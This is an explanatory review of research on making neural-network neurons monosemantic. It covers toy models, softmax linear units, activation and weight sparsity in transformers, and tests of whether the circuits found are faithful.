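Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, used a task in which features reached the network already mixed together. There were 512 features, each present with probability 1/64, so an input contained eight on average. A fixed random matrix compressed the 512 values into 64 numbers, and a network with one layer of ReLU neurons was trained to recover the original values, with squared error as the loss. Most of the networks had 1,024 neurons, more than enough for each feature to have its own. A neuron counted as monosemantic if, when each feature was presented alone, one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of the neuron's summed responses.

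Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached the same loss but had very different neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the features. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, and the polysemantic ones had slightly positive biases.

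A negative bias is useful here because the inputs are noisy. If each feature's direction in the 64-dimensional space has a length of 1, the eight or so features present in an input typically add an error of about 0.2 to the reading of any other feature. A negative bias filters out small readings, which are probably noise. In one trained network, features with a single neuron produced almost no output until their strength reached about 0.4. Making features four times rarer weakened the noise, and this threshold fell to about 0.3. In the copying task of *Toy Models of Superposition*, there was no noise to remove, and the hidden biases became positive and undid the alignment between features and neurons.

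Jermyn and colleagues then started training with all the biases near −1. No neurons fired at first, so gradient descent could not train them. The team slowly shrank the biases until neurons began to fire, and stopped halfway through training. Networks trained this way had mostly monosemantic neurons at every learning rate. Penalising activity, which in theory should favour putting features on separate neurons, worked about as well.

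With 16 to 128 neurons, the negative start made no measurable difference to the loss. With 256 to 512, it made the loss slightly worse, and with more than 512, when every feature could have its own neuron, it made the loss slightly better. Adding neurons also increased the number of monosemantic ones. However, the method produced almost no monosemantic neurons when an average input contained about twice as many features as the 64 numbers used to represent them.

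Even the cleanest networks kept some neurons that responded to most features. There were 65 of them when the input had 64 dimensions, 33 when it had 32, and about 130 when it had 128. Together they add roughly 9–16% of the feature's strength to each output. This corrects for the monosemantic neurons, which output zero for weak features that may be present. The correction is almost linear, and a linear map from 64 numbers needs only about 64 neurons, which explains why there are so few. Their positive biases keep their ReLUs in the linear range, so nothing pushes them to specialise. A researcher who labelled the other neurons correctly would understand most of the network but miss a small part of every output.

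### An activation function that suppresses spread-out features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to produce alignment in real language models by replacing the activation function. The usual choice at the time, GELU, multiplies each neuron's input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on that input. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, uses a number that depends on the other neurons too:

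SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / (sum of exp(xⱼ) over all neurons j in the layer)

Suppose a layer has four neurons. If a feature lies on one of them, the neurons' inputs might be (4, 0, 0, 0), which SoLU turns into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If the feature is spread evenly across all four with the same sum of squares, the inputs are (2, 2, 2, 2), which SoLU turns into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The aligned feature keeps about 95% of its size, while the spread-out one shrinks to a quarter.

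On its own, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The team solved this by adding layer normalization, which rescales the activations, straight after SoLU. Models with up to about 50 billion parameters then performed like ordinary models within about 5% of their size.

Team members looked at about 20 passages that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which kind of model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without. The raters saw only 60 neurons from each model, so this 9-point gap could easily be due to chance.

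The added normalization also weakens the case that SoLU changed what the models compute. Layer normalization gives the same result when all its inputs are multiplied by the same factor, so if SoLU shrinks a whole pattern to a quarter of its size, normalization enlarges it again. It also cancels the sum in SoLU's formula, which divides every neuron's activation equally. Later layers therefore receive the same input as if each neuron had computed x × exp(x) independently. This function still favours strong inputs, since an input of 4 produces an output about 80 times as large as an input of 1. But the suppression of one neuron by the others appears only in the activations the raters examined, which the team recorded before normalization.

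Elhage and colleagues suspected that the models were using small activations to carry features that did not align with neurons. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responded to "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after normalization than before. The check was informal and not blinded, and it covered only one neuron. If they are right, SoLU made some features easier to find and others harder, and someone who looked only at the activations before normalization could wrongly conclude that they had found every feature.

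The team took the loss of performance, and its recovery once small activations could pass through, as moderate evidence that ordinary models use superposition. But the recovery may have happened partly because normalization makes a network easier to train, which was why they had added it. They later became more pessimistic about their interpretability measure because it covered only strong activations, which are a poor guide when a model has been designed to make them clean.

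### Limiting how many neurons can fire

A stricter approach is to let only a few neurons fire at a time. Bricken and colleagues trained language models in which just one neuron could be active. This rules out superposition, but many neurons were still polysemantic.

They explained the result with a small example. Suppose four features, A to D, are equally common, never occur together, and each predict a different next word. The network has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two words.

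| What the neuron fires for | Cross-entropy loss | Squared error of the predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A only | ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82 | 0.5 |
| A or B | ln 2 = 0.69 | 0.5 |

Language models normally train on cross-entropy loss, which is lower for a polysemantic neuron than for a monosemantic one, whereas squared error is the same for both. Jermyn and colleagues used squared error, so their finding that monosemantic solutions do not increase the loss may not apply to language models. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not make a language model fully monosemantic, and used sparse autoencoders instead.

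The example assumes there are too few neurons, though. With four neurons, each feature could have its own and the loss would be zero. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) combined a limit on activity with very wide layers. They trained small language models on simple children's stories, and in their main model only the eight most active of the 8,192 neurons in each layer could fire on each token. GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons based on their strongest activations, then used each description to predict whether new passages would activate the neuron, a test on which guessing would be right half the time.

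| Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Accuracy of the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | None | 0.565 |
| 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
| 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Extra neurons helped only a little until the researchers also limited how many could fire. But the limit made each neuron less useful, since the model with 8,192 neurons per layer only matched the loss of the ordinary model with 1,024. Children's stories need far fewer features than the whole internet, so this result doesn't show that 8,192 neurons, or even a million, would be enough for a general language model.

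Korznikov and colleagues then did the reverse, training an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, to see how it would represent neurons whose meanings they already knew. Each sparse neuron mostly influenced about 20 neurons in the new layer, and about 150 sparse neurons accounted for most of each new neuron's activity. One new neuron responded to four unrelated patterns, including "own" before a part of the body and "upon" before an expression of time.

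This is unusually direct evidence that compressing a layer can produce polysemantic neurons. But a shortage of neurons explains only part of the mixing. The new layer had an eighth as many neurons, so if each sparse neuron's feature is spread over 20 new neurons, each new neuron helps represent about 8 × 20 = 160 features. In a full-width layer, the same spread would still give each neuron about 20 features. The new layer also had no limit on activity, which may be why the features spread out. Training a full-width copy without the limit would separate the two effects.

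### Removing most of the connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the weights instead. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left. They also limited activity mildly, allowing about a quarter of the units at each point to be active.

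Limiting the number of non-zero weights encourages alignment because a spread-out feature takes more weights to read. A neuron can read a feature on one coordinate of the residual stream with a single weight, but needs ten weights if the feature is spread over ten coordinates. The limit also gives the residual stream meaningful axes, because rotating the stream would turn the zeros into small non-zero weights and exceed the limit.

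Jermyn and colleagues had also tried removing connections and found that this made the loss much worse. They chose the remaining connections at random before training, whereas Gao and colleagues let training determine which ones to keep.

The models learned to write Python code, and the team tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, the team gave a switch to every unit, meaning each neuron, each attention channel, and each coordinate of the residual stream where a layer reads or writes. Switching a unit off fixed its activation at its average over the training data. They then trained only the switches, to keep the loss on the task low with as few units as possible. At the same accuracy, these models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar overall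 loss.

### A circuit for closing quotation marks

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. It works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. A positive value makes the model close with a double mark, and a negative value makes it close with a single one.

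We can read each weight in this circuit on its own because it connects units whose meanings are clear. But the circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine. A full account of these units would have to explain the other 32.

The team also tested its explanation of another circuit, which determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.25 over eight tokens but only 0.05 over 40, so the team predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a simple one. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting behavior on new inputs is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because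 the prediction could easily have been wrong.

### Whether the small circuits are real

The search for a small circuit can produce one that the model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then ran the search on a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that was over 95% accurate, although the model had never learned such a rule. The circuit for the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" had about 10 units.

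Drori also tested sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", which should continue with "her". The search for circuits used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that does not fit the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong, so they must have used a different rule from the model.

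Drori set removed units to zero instead of their averages, and acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful circuits. The criticism also concerns the search, not the sparse training, so a test that needs no circuit is useful. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time from the full model and asked a language model to write a rule for when the weight mattered. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else had to undo no more than 25%. The rule also had to hold up across fresh samples of text.

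In Gao and colleagues' model, 15% of the non-zero weights passed. In a sparse model that Drori trained, 9.6% passed, compared with 1.5% in an ordinary model with the same design. The rules could mention only nearby words, so weights that depend on broader meaning had little chance of passing. Even so, most of the non-zero weights in sparse models have no tested explanation.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also examined a neuron that responds to numbers and found that its nine incoming weights had more specific roles. Some mattered for one-digit numbers, and others for two-digit or three-digit ones. "Numbers" is a fair label for the neuron, but it doesn't describe what each weight contributes.

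### What sparse weights cost

Removing more weights from a model of a given size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both, because there are more possible connections to select from and each neuron has fewer non-zero ones. The team could not scale the models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. Units in the circuits for harder tasks still had several roles.

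Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because modern chips multiply full blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones. Gao and colleagues think sparse models will probably never match ordinary ones in efficiency, so they also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary one.

The researchers trained a sparse model alongside the ordinary one, with a "bridge" before each attention and MLP layer that translates activations between the two. The combined system had to make the right predictions even when it switched from one model to the other partway through. The researchers then changed a single unit in the sparse model, which tracks the type of quotation mark, and translated the change back to the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation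 mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

These two cases show that the bridges can find directions that influence the ordinary model, but the bridges don't make that model's own neurons easier to read. The aligned features are in the sparse model, so, as with a transcoder, a researcher still has to check that the ordinary model computes its answers the same way.

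### What this suggests about ordinary networks

In toy networks with equal losses, the learning rate or the starting biases alone can determine whether features align with neurons. This is further evidence that neurons can become polysemantic even when there is no shortage of them. It also fits Cammarata's finding that a better architecture made the last layer of an image classifier readable.

Adding neurons may also do little by itself. In the models trained on children's stories, a 32-fold increase in width improved the descriptions less than limiting activity did. Ordinary language models usually neither strictly limit activity nor directly penalize it, so we should expect their features to align with neurons less reliably than in networks designed for that alignment.

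Some neurons in ordinarily trained models have clear meanings, such as those that respond to French. The experiments with sparse models show that added constraints are enough to align features with neurons, but they can't explain why alignment occurs without those constraints. To find out, researchers would have to change one part of ordinary training at a time, such as the starting biases or the weight decay, and count the aligned neurons in models that reach the same loss.
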